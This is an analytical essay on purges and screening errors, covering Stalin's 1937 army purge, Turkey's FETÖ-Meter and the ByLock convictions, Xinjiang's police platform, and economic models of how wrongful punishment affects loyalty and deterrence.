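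Zakharov and Sonin looked for clusters in 6,749 pairs of commanders and their direct subordinates. Repression of one member of a pair barely predicted what happened to the other, with correlations below 0.06. Officers who had served under Tukhachevsky or his co-defendants were slightly more likely to be arrested while that case was unfolding, but not afterwards. An officer's risk of arrest rose by about 28% if any past or present commander was arrested, but roughly doubled if the officer was Latvian. Zakharov and Sonin conclude that the purge was preventive.

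That inference goes a little too far. The scattered pattern is good evidence that the NKVD was not uncovering a real conspiracy along the chain of command, but it doesn't show what Stalin believed. A ruler who wrongly thought that German intelligence had recruited officers throughout the army would look for officers with trips to Germany or foreign relatives, and his arrests would be scattered too. Forced confessions and malicious letters could also spread arrests around the army. The typical commander and subordinate worked together for only about ten months, so studying these pairs may not reveal the friendships that a real plot would depend on.

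Whitewood argues that Stalin did believe in the plot. In early 1937 rumours of disloyal generals arrived from Berlin and Paris, and on 10 May the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, sent Stalin a long report on spies in the army. Stalin only transferred Tukhachevsky and some of the other generals at first, then had them arrested a week or two later. Whitewood thinks Stalin used the time to check the charges, but important documents remain closed, so this is partly conjecture.

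If Stalin was checking the accusation against Tukhachevsky in 1937, his method could hardly have cleared anyone. In 1930, when the secret police had also accused Tukhachevsky of plotting, Stalin arranged for him to face his accusers and then declared him "100% clean". In 1937 the new evidence consisted of confessions that the NKVD had extracted from other prisoners. These confessions had the same errors as the original false accusation, but each one made it look better supported.

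Whitewood agrees with Zakharov and Sonin that there was no real plot of the kind the NKVD described, but they explain Stalin's actions differently. Whitewood argues that he greatly overestimated the number of traitors, while Zakharov and Sonin argue that he was willing to sacrifice many loyal officers to prevent a coup. Under the decision rule, both explanations can produce the same list of officers, so the difference did not matter to those on it. False positives did not restrain Stalin in either account.

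### Did the purge remove the best officers?

All else being equal, a 40-year-old general had a 66% chance of being repressed, compared with 38% for a 60-year-old. Zakharov and Sonin take this as a sign that Stalin targeted talented officers. If the army promoted people for both merit and length of service, the younger of two officers with the same rank was probably more talented.

A second set of data, on 1,107 men who were generals when Germany invaded in June 1941, supports this. About 35% of them were promoted before the war ended. Each additional year of age lowered the chance of promotion by about 1.8 percentage points, so the army seems to have preferred younger commanders when it needed to win battles, the sort of men the purge had been most likely to remove.

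Age is only a rough measure of ability. Zakharov and Sonin suggest that younger men may also have been targeted because they seemed bolder and more likely to attempt a coup. Some may have risen quickly through patronage, and during the war youth may have helped with stamina as much as with judgement. The Order of the Red Banner is a more direct sign of merit, and officers who had won it by 1926, when it was the only Soviet military decoration, were at no greater risk than others. Higher rank in the old imperial army and early military education did seem to raise an officer's risk, but neither effect is statistically secure. The claim that the purge fell harder on abler generals is therefore plausible but unproven, although there is strong evidence that it fell harder on younger ones.

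Historians also disagree about how much the purge contributed to the disasters of 1941. Quarterly Review's *Whitewashing the Great Terror*, a hostile review of Whitewood's book on the purge, says the purge had "grievous consequences in 1941". Zakharov and Sonin cite work showing that it left key posts empty or held by inexperienced officers, made accidents more frequent and weakened discipline.

Those who play down the purges' effect on the army can point to the army's rapid growth before the war, which would have put inexperienced officers in command anyway. Losses were also lighter among lower ranks. In the Pacific Fleet, the NKVD arrested 29 of the 34 most senior captains but only 99 of 879 captain-lieutenants, several ranks below. Harrison (2005), in *Stalin and Our Times*, counts Stalin's failure to prepare for the German attack among his worst mistakes, one that would have badly harmed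 an unpurged army too. Losing 87% of its corps commanders must have harmed the army, but nobody has separated that harm from the other causes of the defeats that followed.

### What the regime did about its mistakes

The regime corrected some of its errors. It reinstated more than 11,000 of the roughly 35,000 army leaders it had discharged, according to Whitewood. At least 95 of the 117 generals whom the NKVD arrested and released went back to the armed forces. The regime could not reinstate the 780 who had been shot, so milder punishment has a practical advantage even for a ruler who doesn't care about justice, because an army can take back suspects it has only dismissed.

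In November 1938 Stalin stopped the mass operations and replaced Yezhov, whom he later had executed. A commission then reported that NKVD officers had fabricated cases and relied on torture. Gregory and colleagues point out that Stalin could blame Yezhov for the excesses because 300,615 sentences had been approved only within the NKVD, though Yezhov insisted under interrogation that he had kept Stalin informed. In March 1939 Stalin admitted that the party purge had caught many innocent communists, but said it had given the party unity and new energy.

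So the discovery of false positives did have political consequences, but the police chief suffered them. Stalin could act on weak evidence for more than a year and then present himself as the person who had stopped it.

### What did Stalin gain?

No coup followed the purges, and Stalin stayed in power until he died in 1953, even though the defeats of 1941 would have given his generals a motive and an opportunity to remove him. In a passage that Harrison quotes, Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov later defended the purges, saying that a few unnecessary deaths were justified to make sure nobody wavered during the war.

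In Zakharov and Sonin's model, a purge can lower the risk of a coup even if all the victims are innocent. If any of twelve generals might one day start a coup, removing four at random has a one-in-three chance of removing the future leader and also breaks some of the links through which a coup could spread. This works only if the purge does not drive the survivors to act, and timing may have helped Stalin avoid that. The NKVD concentrated on the higher ranks at first, and it mostly left military lawyers, who might have obstructed the arrests, until the second half of 1938.

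Harrison adds that a ruler can benefit from a reputation for cruelty and caprice. Subordinates can work out how much disobedience he will tolerate if they think he carefully weighs the drawbacks of punishing them. They will be more careful if they think he enjoys punishing people even when it harms him. Harrison also argues that a dictator who wants to maximise his power will keep increasing repression after it starts to reduce loyalty, because the extra fear still discourages people from acting against him.

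None of this shows that the purge saved Stalin. There was no plot in 1937, so he may have been in little danger, and nobody can observe what the generals would have done in 1941 if he hadn't purged them. Soviet soldiers also had other reasons to keep fighting, including the Germans' treatment of prisoners and Stalin's brutal wartime discipline. The outcome shows only that a ruler can make false accusations on an enormous scale and survive.

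### Would Stalin have used AI?

*The Great Terror on steroids* (2025) is a thought experiment in which Stalin's officials start using a predictive tool in July 1936 to find supposed Trotskyists in the Communist Party. The tool is a neural network trained on thousands of files about communists around the world, each labelled by whether the person stayed loyal to the party leadership in a crisis. It compares a member's birthplace, family, jobs, travel and contacts with those of people who turned against their leaders.

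The author expects the tool to screen the whole party much faster than the police could. It would also make interrogation unnecessary, so prisoners would not be tortured into naming their friends, and there would probably be less terror overall. But the tool would still flag many innocent people. Foreign communist parties had different ideas of disloyalty, and some had treated members as disloyal for supporting Stalin before he had won. The foreign files would also contain little about grievances specific to the Soviet Union, such as losing relatives when the state seized the farms. The author concludes that Stalin would probably have preferred the purge as it was, because it made party members watch one another and turned those who took part into accomplices who were grateful to have survived.

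The rest of the history gives reason to doubt that a better screening tool would reduce terror. If the leadership sets a quota, a better tool changes which people the police arrest but not how many. A tool that screened the whole party would also give the leadership more suspects to choose from. A score would not remove the reasons for interrogating people either, because Stalin wanted confessions and justifications as well as names. Zakharov and Sonin describe him ordering subordinates to find evidence against groups he already suspected.

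The argument about Stalin's preference is more convincing, but it applies mainly to the party. Public meetings and denunciations can make people complicit only if they know what is going on. Order 00447 was top secret, and the court that condemned Tukhachevsky met behind closed doors. In those cases Stalin would have given up little by letting a machine draw up the lists, and he would have had fewer policemen to worry about. Even in the party, officials could have taken the names from a machine and still held the meetings at which members denounced the people on the list.

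The imagined tool also cannot explain its choices, so the officials using it would have no answer if Stalin asked why they had arrested one person and spared another. This weakness matters less now because a language model can write a reason for every name, although the reason may have little to do with how it reached the score. That would have suited the NKVD, which often chose its victims first and looked for evidence afterwards. Its officers had to search a suspect's flat to find a calendar with the Tsar's portrait, but software that had read all his letters would almost always find something that served equally well as evidence.

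## What happened when Turkey and China let data systems pick suspects?

The Turkish navy began scoring its officers in a spreadsheet after an attempted coup in 2016. On 15 July that year, soldiers occupied the Bosphorus bridges, bombed the parliament and seized state media offices, but the coup collapsed within hours. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim preacher in the United States and a former ally of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. It calls Gülen's movement FETÖ, short for Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation. The movement denies any part in the coup.

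The soldiers on the bridges were easy to identify. The government also wanted to find secret Gülenists who had done nothing that night, and for that it needed other evidence.

### How the FETÖ-Meter worked

*Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021), a study for the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes the FETÖ-Meter, a tool the Turkish navy built. Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı designed it in Excel, and a special unit in the navy's personnel department started work in September 2016. With only an order from the navy's commander as authority, the unit gathered data from 16 ministries and 25 other public bodies, including 19 million lines of bank records and the phone and internet records of about a million mobile numbers.

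People chose the FETÖ-Meter's criteria and assigned points to each, and the spreadsheet added them up, whereas a modern AI system would have learned from data. Yaycı put the total at 97 main criteria and about 290 sub-criteria. In 2018 the pro-government journalist Nedim Şener published a scorecard, which Yaycı confirmed was genuine, with only 58 main criteria. The state news agency counted 70. The list seems to have grown over time. These are some of the entries on Şener's card.

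| What the officer had done | Points |
|---|---|
| Used or downloaded ByLock, a messaging app | 4.000 |
| Donated to an organisation that the government closed after the coup | 3.000 |
| Joined the coup attempt, or come under suspicion of it | 1.800–3.000 |
| Belonged to an organisation that the government closed, such as a trade union | 2.000 |
| Had a relative whom an emergency decree dismissed | 0.050–2.500 |
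| Had uneven marks in foreign-language exams | 0.800–1.500 |
| Received high ratings from superiors | 0.200–0.600 |
| Served as a military attaché, at NATO or in another foreign post | 0.100–0.300 |
| Divorced in 2015 or 2016 | 0.150 |
| Married after a very short engagement or none | 0.050 |

Under the card's rules, the navy would monitor an officer with less than 1 point, investigate one with 1 to 2 points, and suspend or dismiss one with 2 to 3. At 3 points or more, dismissal was automatic. Şener wrote that scoring zero was almost impossible, and that even an officer who did would remain under investigation.

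Some of the weights are strange for a tool meant to find plotters. Downloading an app earned more points than taking part in the coup. Donating to a charity that was legal at the time earned as many points as the most serious participation in the coup.

Because officers got points for having dismissed relatives, one mistaken dismissal could also lead to others in the same family. An officer with a dismissed brother might get 2.5 points for that and 0.6 for good ratings, which together are enough for dismissal. His own dismissal would then raise the scores of any other relatives in uniform. New names came from the family register, whereas Stalin's interrogators had to torture prisoners to get them.

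### How a good career became evidence

An officer might have studied for the general staff, taught at a military school, earned high ratings and early promotion, and served at NATO, in an intelligence unit and as an admiral's aide. This career would score 0.85 points using the lowest value in each range on the card, and 3.2 using the highest. The navy would only monitor him at 0.85 but would dismiss him at 3.2, even if he had never met a Gülenist.

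One of the former officers whom Turkut and Yıldız interviewed seems to have lost his job in this way. He had not used ByLock and had no account at Bank Asya, a bank linked to the movement. The navy gave as its reasons his master's degree from Purdue University in the United States, a mark of 97.5 out of 100 in an English exam, a posting as an attaché and his work on sensitive projects.

The Turkish government had a reason for treating success as suspicious. It says Gülenists stole exam papers, sat on recruitment boards and promoted one another. If so, good marks and fast promotion would be more common among secret members than among other officers, and each would be weak evidence of membership. But most armies also promote officers for being good at their jobs, so unless Gülenists held a large share of the top posts, most officers who did well would be innocent.

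Adding up the points makes this worse because the attributes cluster, as Pollanen describes. An attaché's foreign posting, language courses, good ratings and early promotion are all parts of one career, so the spreadsheet counted much the same fact several times.

### The case for the spreadsheet

*Turkish Army taps into technology, intelligence to weed out FETÖ* (2018), published in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, sets out the government's case. Gülen had told his followers to hide their allegiance, and almost all the officers on trial for the coup denied taking part in it. Asking people about their loyalty was therefore useless, so investigators looked for connections that suspects could not explain away. For example, they checked which officers had exactly the same number of right answers in a military school exam. By September 2018 the system had identified 4,500 suspects in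 the navy and 600 civilians allegedly directing members inside the armed forces. Some flagged officers had agreed to cooperate and had exposed others.

The argument has some force, because a secret organisation has to collect money, pass on instructions and place its people, so it leaves more traces than a lone officer with a grievance. Identical exam scores could be evidence of a leaked paper, especially if the officers also made the same mistakes.

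But not all 4,500 suspects were confirmed as members, and the cooperation of flagged officers doesn't prove that they belonged to the movement. According to one interviewee, Yaycı spent almost half of a briefing urging officers to confess and name others in return for a safe way out. An innocent man who expects prison might accept that offer. At another briefing, a commander objected that the criteria made no sense. In his reply, Yaycı treated an innocent explanation as further evidence of guilt. He said that an officer who claimed, for example, to have met his wife on a bus was certainly lying to hide that the movement had arranged the marriage.

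The choice of screeners is another reason for doubt. Yaycı picked the unit's staff himself, partly from officers who had stood trial in earlier conspiracy cases. The government now regards those trials as shams that Gülenists organised, and Daily Sabah confirms that officers jailed in them ran the screening. These officers may have known better than anyone who the Gülenists were, but they also had a strong motive for revenge. A former member of the unit told Turkut and Yıldız that the spreadsheet drew on pre-coup blacklists, which listed officers by their old ranks and included some dead men.

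Statewatch's evidence is also limited. Turkut and Yıldız interviewed ten former members of the navy, whom they found through personal contacts and through one another. All ten had lost their jobs, denied any link to the movement and gone into exile in Europe. Five had received promotions or important posts after the coup, and several had been in submarines or abroad when it happened. Their accounts, some accompanied by official documents, show how the system could go wrong but not how often it did, because the sample includes only dismissed people who say they are innocent.

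### Why the figures disagree

The best-known figure, 810,000, is the number of people the system examined. It exceeds the 570,111 members of the armed forces in 2016 because it includes retired officers and relatives. Most of these people were never candidates for dismissal, so dividing the number of suspects by 810,000 would make the system look far more selective than it was.

Dismissal totals vary mainly by date. The Stockholm Center for Freedom, a monitoring group of Turkish exiles, quotes the minister's figure for 2018 in *Turkish Defence Minister Akar*, and Daily Sabah (2019) gives the military's figure for the following spring. Güven, a journalist writing for the exile outlet Turkish Minute, separates the dismissals that involved the software from the rest.

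| People | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed from the armed forces by emergency decree, 2016–2018 | 13,682 | Turkut and Yıldız |
| Dismissed from the armed forces by late 2018 | 15,153 | Stockholm Center for Freedom |
| Dismissed by April 2019 | 16,540 | Daily Sabah |
| Dismissed by December 2020 | 20,566 | Güven |
| of whom from the navy | 3,934 | Güven |
| of whom in connection with the software | 2,620 | Güven |
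| Dismissed by April 2021 | 21,650 | Turkut and Yıldız |

It is unclear how many of these people lost their jobs because of a score. Turkut and Yıldız attribute all of some 20,300 military dismissals to the FETÖ-Meter. Statewatch's *Algorithmic persecution based on massive privacy violations*, the press release for the same study, puts the number at more than 13,000. Neither figure fits the dates, because the unit did not exist during the first wave of dismissals, and Al-Monitor reported only in March 2019 that the army was about to join the navy in using the tool. Güven's figure of 2,620 is more plausible for the navy, though officials have not confirmed it. The army had a similar system of its own, so algorithms of some kind probably influenced many other dismissals.

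No published figure shows how many of the dismissed were disloyal, and the number would depend on what "disloyal" means. If it means having joined the coup attempt, the General Staff counted 8,651 participants, of whom about 5,750 were neither privates nor cadets. Even if all 5,750 were among the 21,650 people dismissed by April 2021, they would make up only 27% of the dismissed. If it means secret membership of the movement, the share could be far higher, but nobody has a reliable membership list. If it means willingness to join another coup, even an accurate membership list would not show how many were disloyal.

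The government's estimate of the base rate was high. Another investigation looked for officers who had received calls from payphones, which the movement's handlers supposedly used to arrange meetings. Daily Sabah (2018) reported that it found about 50,000 people in the army with suspected links to the movement, nearly six times the number who took part in the coup. A commander who believed that estimate would have been reassured by a spreadsheet that flagged thousands of officers, because it matched what he already thought.

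### ByLock and the 11,480 mistakes

Many civilians also went to prison over ByLock, the item that counted most on the scorecard. ByLock was an encrypted messaging app that ran from March 2014 to February 2016, shutting down months before the coup. The Turkish government says the movement built it for its own members. Statewatch and the Arrested Lawyers Initiative's *Algorithmic persecution and unfair trials in Turkey* disputes this, citing forensic experts and a finding that people had downloaded the app more than 100,000 times from Google's public store. Turkish courts nevertheless treated using ByLock as enough by itself to prove membership of an armed terrorist organisation.

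A court that convicts on this basis assumes that practically no innocent person could have used the app, as if the likelihood ratio for app use were close to that of a DNA match. The claim that somebody had used it was also sometimes wrong. One of the interviewed officers had supposedly been online in the app for 96 hours without a break, which an expert witness called impossible. The navy suspended and dismissed another before the intelligence service had answered its question about him. The service later replied that his phone showed no trace of ByLock.

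In December 2017 Ankara's chief prosecutor admitted a much larger error, announcing that 11,480 phone users had never chosen to connect to ByLock. Other apps, including one that showed the direction of Mecca, had redirected their phones to its servers without their knowledge. Nearly a thousand of these people were in jail. Daily Sabah (2017) reports that the prosecutor promised to request their release if there was no other evidence against them. Hürriyet Daily News' *First releases made in ByLock cases, many others expected to follow* describes the first dozen or so leaving prison that week.

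The error rate depends on which list of users is correct. Reuters' *Turkey to review 11,480 cases linked to app used by coup suspects* gives a total of 215,000 identified users, which would make about one in nineteen wrong. Arrested Lawyers Initiative's *Ever-Changing Evidence* (2018), which follows the official count through its many revisions, has about 90,500 users left after the correction, which would mean one in nine had been wrong.

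The prosecutor blamed the movement itself, saying that one of its programmers had deliberately redirected innocent people's phones to hide the real users among them. If that is true, the Gülenists had found an easy way to attack a screening system, by planting incriminating traces on other people rather than concealing their own. Most people on the list would still have been real users, so the trick would have helped the movement less by diluting the list than by giving every real user an excuse.

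Outsiders found the mistake before the state did. The Verge Today recounts how a digital forensics expert, Tuncay Beşikçi, and a lawyer collected phones and connection records from people who insisted that they had never used the ByLock app, and then persuaded prosecutors to set up a technical team. The accusation could be checked because the records could show whether a phone had opened ByLock or been redirected to it. Such records could not have cleared an officer who was suspected because of good marks and a short engagement.

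The prosecutor's review also corrected only one kind of error. It did not help anyone who had used ByLock without belonging to the movement, or who had belonged to the movement without knowing anything about a coup.

### What the European Court decided

Those other errors reached the European Court of Human Rights through Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a former teacher whom a Turkish court had convicted of membership mainly because of ByLock. The court's *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023) reports that its Grand Chamber found, by 11 votes to 6, that Turkey had broken the rule against punishment without law. The judges also found, by 16 to 1, that his trial had been unfair and, unanimously, that the conviction had violated his freedom of association, because the Turkish courts had also held his trade union membership against him. They objected that the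 Turkish courts had inferred guilt almost automatically from use of the app, which left him with no real way to contest it. They did not decide whether he was a Gülenist.

The Court called the problem systemic and told Turkey to take general measures to fix it. About 8,500 similar applications were already pending, and the authorities had identified around 100,000 users. Turkey's justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, called the ruling unacceptable and said the judges had no right to re-examine evidence that Turkish courts had found sufficient, according to Euronews (2023). In September 2024 the court in Kayseri that retried Yalçınkaya convicted him again and declared its original judgment lawful.

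The European Court of Human Rights has since applied the same reasoning to large batches of people. Its *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2025) covers 239 applications, and the Stockholm Center for Freedom reports three more judgments in December 2025 covering 2,420. In May 2026 the Grand Chamber found in favour of another convicted man, Şaban Yasak, overturning a 2024 decision against him. Samanyolu Haber's *AİHM’den Türkiye aleyhine emsal karar* (2026) reports three judgments in September 2026 covering another 947 people. After those rulings, Mustafa Yeneroğlu, an independent member of the Turkish parliament, called for a law allowing new trials for people convicted over ByLock, according to Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026).

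Few of these victories have led to acquittals in Turkey. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026) cites Turkish government figures showing that courts had reopened 1,499 cases after European rulings. By December 2026, 24 of them, or 1.6%, had ended in a final acquittal.

### What the purge did to the Turkish forces

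By April 2021 Turkey's armed forces had lost the equivalent of 3.8% of their 2016 strength, and the losses fell heavily on people who were hard to replace. By late 2018 the purge had removed 150 generals and admirals. The air force dismissed so many pilots within weeks of the coup that an emergency decree in August 2016 let former military pilots return. Fighter pilots take years to train, so recalling those who had left for the airlines was one of the few quick remedies.

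The spreadsheet cannot have caused the pilot shortage, which came from the first, hurried round of dismissals, before Yaycı's unit began work. Its later effect on the forces is hard to separate from that of everything else, though we can guess which officers it harmed most. Historians have to infer from ages and decorations whether Stalin's purge fell on the ablest officers. The Turkish scorecard, however, gave points toward suspicion for high marks, early promotion, foreign languages and good ratings, so its false positives must have fallen disproportionately on the kind of officers the navy had thought its best.

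The army also kept functioning. Turkey sent troops into northern Syria in August 2016, less than six weeks after the coup attempt, and mounted further large operations there in 2018 and 2019. An unpurged army might have fought better or with fewer losses, but the purge did not prevent Erdoğan from using the army abroad.

### Xinjiang's police platform

China's best-documented system of this kind screened a population rather than officials. In Xinjiang, a region of north-western China where many Uyghurs and other Muslims live, police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch took apart the platform's phone app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found instructions for officials to look out for 36 types of people, including those who rarely spoke to their neighbours, often avoided the front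 door or used an unusual amount of electricity.

In one week in June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang, according to leaked government bulletins that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 as the *China Cables*. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Together that is 67% of those flagged. The four prefectures had roughly ten million inhabitants, so the platform flagged about one person in 400 that week.

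That 67% is the share of flags on which officials acted. It is not a predictive value, because it doesn't measure how many of the people flagged had planned violence. In a later leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, Human Rights Watch found a woman whom the platform had flagged for links to a "sensitive" country. She had received four phone calls from her sister abroad. The calls were real, so an investigator who checked them would have confirmed the flag.

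Another leaked bulletin concerned Zapya, a file-sharing app with more than 1.8 million users in Xinjiang. It ordered officials to investigate about 40,000 of them one by one, and to send people for training if suspicion could not be ruled out. These investigations might have removed false positives, but finding nothing against a suspect was not enough to clear them. Yaycı took the same approach when he told an officer that the officer's wife was a ByLock user. The officer said that this was impossible, and Yaycı answered, "prove it, if you are innocent".

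Much of this would be different inside an army. Chinese leaders could intern Uyghur farmers without weakening their own hold on power, but they need their officers. The platform also monitored Muslims far more closely than other people, much as the NKVD's national operations selected victims by ethnicity. The lesson from how officials handled the list still applies. A low cutoff or weak evidence does not lead to mass detention if investigators must find proof before they act, but the same list becomes a purge if they must find proof before they let someone go.

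The people who ran the system were also under suspicion. According to leaked party documents published by the *New York Times* in 2019, the party opened more than 12,000 investigations in 2017 into members in Xinjiang for failings in the "fight against separatism", about twenty times as many as in 2016. An official deciding whether to release somebody therefore had to consider how it would reflect on his own loyalty. He could be ruined for releasing a real militant but was unlikely to be punished for detaining an innocent farmer.

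### Did mistakes hold either government back?

Both governments had good reason to know that their systems made errors. Turkey published a figure for its largest error, though only after outsiders had done much of the work of uncovering it. In Xinjiang, the evidence of awareness comes from inside the party. Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand county, in effect noticed the calibration dilemma when he came to believe that rounding up so many people would deepen resentment and hurt the economy.

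Turkey had more ways to correct its mistakes. A special commission reviewed dismissals from all public jobs, and by May 2021 it had accepted 14,072 of the 115,130 cases it had decided, or 12%. This can't be read as an error rate, because Turkut and Yıldız find that the commission lacked independence and gave little explanation of its criteria. It rejected the cases of all ten people they interviewed. Still, the government's own body concluded that about one in eight of the dismissals it reviewed should not stand. Güven cites an exiled colleague who says that the software also flagged some nationalist officers, whom the navy then took off the list. If so, officers could be spared because they were politically useful, while innocent officers stayed on the list.

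In Xinjiang, Wang quietly released more than 7,000 detainees. The party removed him from his post, prosecuted him, and circulated his confession as a warning to other officials. In late 2019 the regional government announced that everyone in the camps had completed their training. It described this as a success and admitted no mistakes.

Errors do not seem to have slowed the screening. After the prosecutor's admission in December 2017, the Turkish navy went on using ByLock as a criterion and the army adopted the spreadsheet. Total dismissals from the forces rose from 15,153 in late 2018 to 21,650 in April 2021, with another 3,157 cases in progress. Turkey still had elections, defence lawyers, some independent journalists and a treaty binding it to a European court, so one would expect false positives to have restrained it more than they would restrain a full dictatorship.

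In May 2020 Erdoğan demoted Yaycı, the spreadsheet's designer, who resigned two days later, according to Duvar English's *Rear admiral known with anti-Gülen stance resigns after being demoted by Erdoğan*. It is unclear whether the spreadsheet had anything to do with the demotion, and the dismissals continued after he left.

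## What do wrongful purges cost the ruler?

In the decision rule, the number w stands for everything a ruler loses when he removes a loyal officer. Stalin and Erdoğan both acted as if w were small. It includes the officer's lost work, but a wrongful purge can also weaken other officers' reasons for staying loyal, leave worse people in charge, push frightened men into plotting and let a foreign enemy choose the victims. The ruler can counter most of these harms, though some of the countermeasures have serious drawbacks too.

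### Does loyalty still pay?

People have less reason to obey a ruler who may punish them anyway. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) show how much less in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey for an economics dictionary. In their model, a person compares what he expects to lose by breaking the law with what he expects to lose by keeping it.

The same comparison works for an officer deciding whether to join a plot. Write g for what he would gain by joining and s for the harm that punishment would do him. The system flags him with probability d if he is disloyal and f if he is loyal, and the ruler punishes everyone it flags. The officer stays loyal if

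g < (d − f) × s.

Polinsky and Shavell credit the economist Ivan Png with showing that both kinds of error weaken deterrence. Missing more traitors lowers d, the chance that a traitor is caught, and punishing more loyal officers raises f, the chance that a loyal officer is punished. Either change narrows the gap between d and f.

The base rate does not appear in this formula, so the test's predictive value doesn't matter to the officer. He cares how much more likely he is to suffer if he turns traitor, whatever share of the others on the list are guilty. In the National Research Council's polygraph example, the cutoff with the worst predictive value has the widest gap between a traitor's chance of being flagged and a loyal person's.

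| Cutoff | Detection rate | False positive rate | Gap | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 16% | 64 points | 0.5% |
| Middle | 50% | 3.4% | 47 points | 1.4% |
| High | 20% | 0.4% | 20 points | 4.9% |

Suppose an officer would lose 100 units if punished and expects to gain 50 from joining a plot. At the low cutoff, his expected loss from punishment is 80 if he joins and 16 if he doesn't. Joining adds 64 to his expected loss, which is more than the 50 he would gain, so he stays loyal. At the middle cutoff, joining adds only 47, so he joins. The low cutoff is the only one of the three that deters him, even though 199 of every 200 people it flags are wrongly flagged.

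A ruler who wants to frighten his officers may therefore accept more false positives than one who only wants to remove spies, but only up to a point. The deterrent is strongest when the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate is widest. If scores follow the two bell curves, this happens close to the low cutoff, where the system flags about 82% of spies and 18% of loyal staff. Lowering the cutoff further weakens the deterrent because the false positive rate rises faster than the detection rate. If he picks victims at random, the two rates are equal, and even a death penalty gives nobody a reason to stay loyal.

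The gap between a loyal and a disloyal person's chance of being flagged also varies from person to person, and screening by ethnicity or career gives the people under most suspicion the least reason to be loyal. A military attaché whose career looks suspicious might have a 70% chance of being flagged if he is loyal and 85% if he is not, so loyalty lowers his risk by only 15 percentage points. In the Red Army purge, an average Russian general had a 53% chance of repression. Even if the police had caught every real plotter, staying loyal could have lowered his risk by at most 47 points. For a Latvian general, who faced a 90% chance, it could have lowered the risk by at most 10.

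Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested how wrongful punishment and wrongful acquittal affect theft among students in Milan. Each student could steal €10 from a stranger, and a convicted thief paid a €10 fine. When the authorities made no mistakes, 29% stole. This rose to 81% when half of the thieves escaped punishment, and to 87% when, instead, half of the honest students were fined. In a second experiment, in which each student made a single choice, 75% stole when thieves could escape punishment and 92% when honest students could be fined.

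Punishing the innocent weakened deterrence more than missing the guilty did, apparently because the fine took everything an honest student had. The difference disappeared when Rizzolli and Stanca adjusted the students' starting money to make the stakes comparable. An officer who loses his career or his life also loses nearly everything, so false positives may harm loyalty more than the simple subtraction suggests. But the size of the effect is a poor guide to dictatorships, because a dictator can threaten far worse than the fine in the experiment. That fine was no bigger than the theft, so any error made stealing profitable on average.

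A harsher penalty can deter plotters, but it also makes loyal service more dangerous. If the ruler triples the penalty to 300, joining the plot adds 59 to an officer's expected loss even at the high cutoff, which outweighs the 50 on offer. At the low cutoff, a loyal officer's expected loss rises from 16 to 48. Rizzolli and Stanca credit *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1992) with the point that wrongful punishment discourages people from taking part in a useful activity at all. Talented people may therefore avoid the army or leave it early, unless the ruler conscripts them and closes the border.

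The ruler also weakens deterrence against more serious offences if he punishes every offence with equal severity. Polinsky and Shavell note that a kidnapper has less reason to spare his victim if the law punishes kidnapping as harshly as murder. In the same way, an officer who expects to be shot for a careless joke has little more to fear from joining a plot.

An easier response is to hide the mistakes. Rizzolli and Stanca mention the economist Isaac Ehrlich's objection that convicting an innocent person may strengthen deterrence if everyone else believes he was guilty. A forced confession helps create that belief, and a plausible explanation written by a language model would too. Hiding mistakes works less well inside an officer corps, where the victim's colleagues knew him and may know the charge is false.

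### Who remains after a purge?

Rulers have also used purges to make people work harder and to get rid of careerists, who joined for the privileges. *Mass Purges* (Montagnes and Wolton 2019) models a ruler who wants committed officials but can't tell which ones are. The ruler sees only whether each official succeeds at his task. Committed officials care more about the result, so they work harder and fail less often than careerists. The ruler decides in advance how violent the purge will be, then replaces some or all of the officials who fail.

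More violence always makes everyone work harder. At first it also helps the ruler select better officials. Purging has drawbacks for the ruler, so one who uses little violence removes only some of the officials who fail. As violence increases, the failure rate falls faster among committed officials than among opportunists, because committed officials have more to lose from dismissal. Failure then becomes a clearer sign of opportunism, and the ruler removes a larger share of those who fail.

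The improvement stops once the ruler is removing everyone who fails. The next table uses the values behind Montagnes and Wolton's graphs, with a third of the officials committed at the start. Severity is the number of percentage points that fear adds to every official's chance of success. The table covers two cases, one in which replacements are no better than the original staff and one in which they are better, with two-thirds of them committed.

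| Severity | Committed officials who succeed | Opportunists who succeed | Committed share of survivors | Committed share of new staff, replacements no better | Committed share of new staff, better replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 10% | 66% | 40% | 66% |
| 30 | 58% | 30% | 49% | 40% | 60% |
| 60 | 88% | 60% | 42% | 40% | 50% |

At a severity of 60, terrified opportunists do well enough to survive, so the ruler can learn little about commitment from success. With ordinary replacements, the extra terror makes the staff work harder but doesn't make them better. With good replacements, it makes the staff worse, because fewer opportunists fail and make room for the replacements. Stalin seems to have noticed this problem. Montagnes and Wolton quote him as saying that "saboteurs disguise themselves by over-fulfilling the plan".

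A ruler who draws Stalin's conclusion may start removing successful officials too. In the model, this makes sense only if the replacements are much better than the existing staff and neither purging nor violence does him much harm. Officials also work less hard, because success protects them less. If he removes everyone who fails and a fifth of those who succeed, success raises an official's chance of survival by 80 percentage points instead of 100, and effort falls by a fifth, by the same calculation that applies to loyalty.

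The historical evidence for the model is suggestive at best. Montagnes and Wolton report that Soviet party purges in the 1930s expelled between 5% and 22% of members, while milder Chinese campaigns under Mao expelled between 9% and 23%. The more violent purges did not expel a larger share of members, which is consistent with the model but also with many other explanations. Montagnes and Wolton also expected Turkey's purge to have predictable targets because it was fairly mild. This seems to conflict with a naval scorecard that counted good ratings against an officer, although the model explicitly excludes purges based on visible traits.

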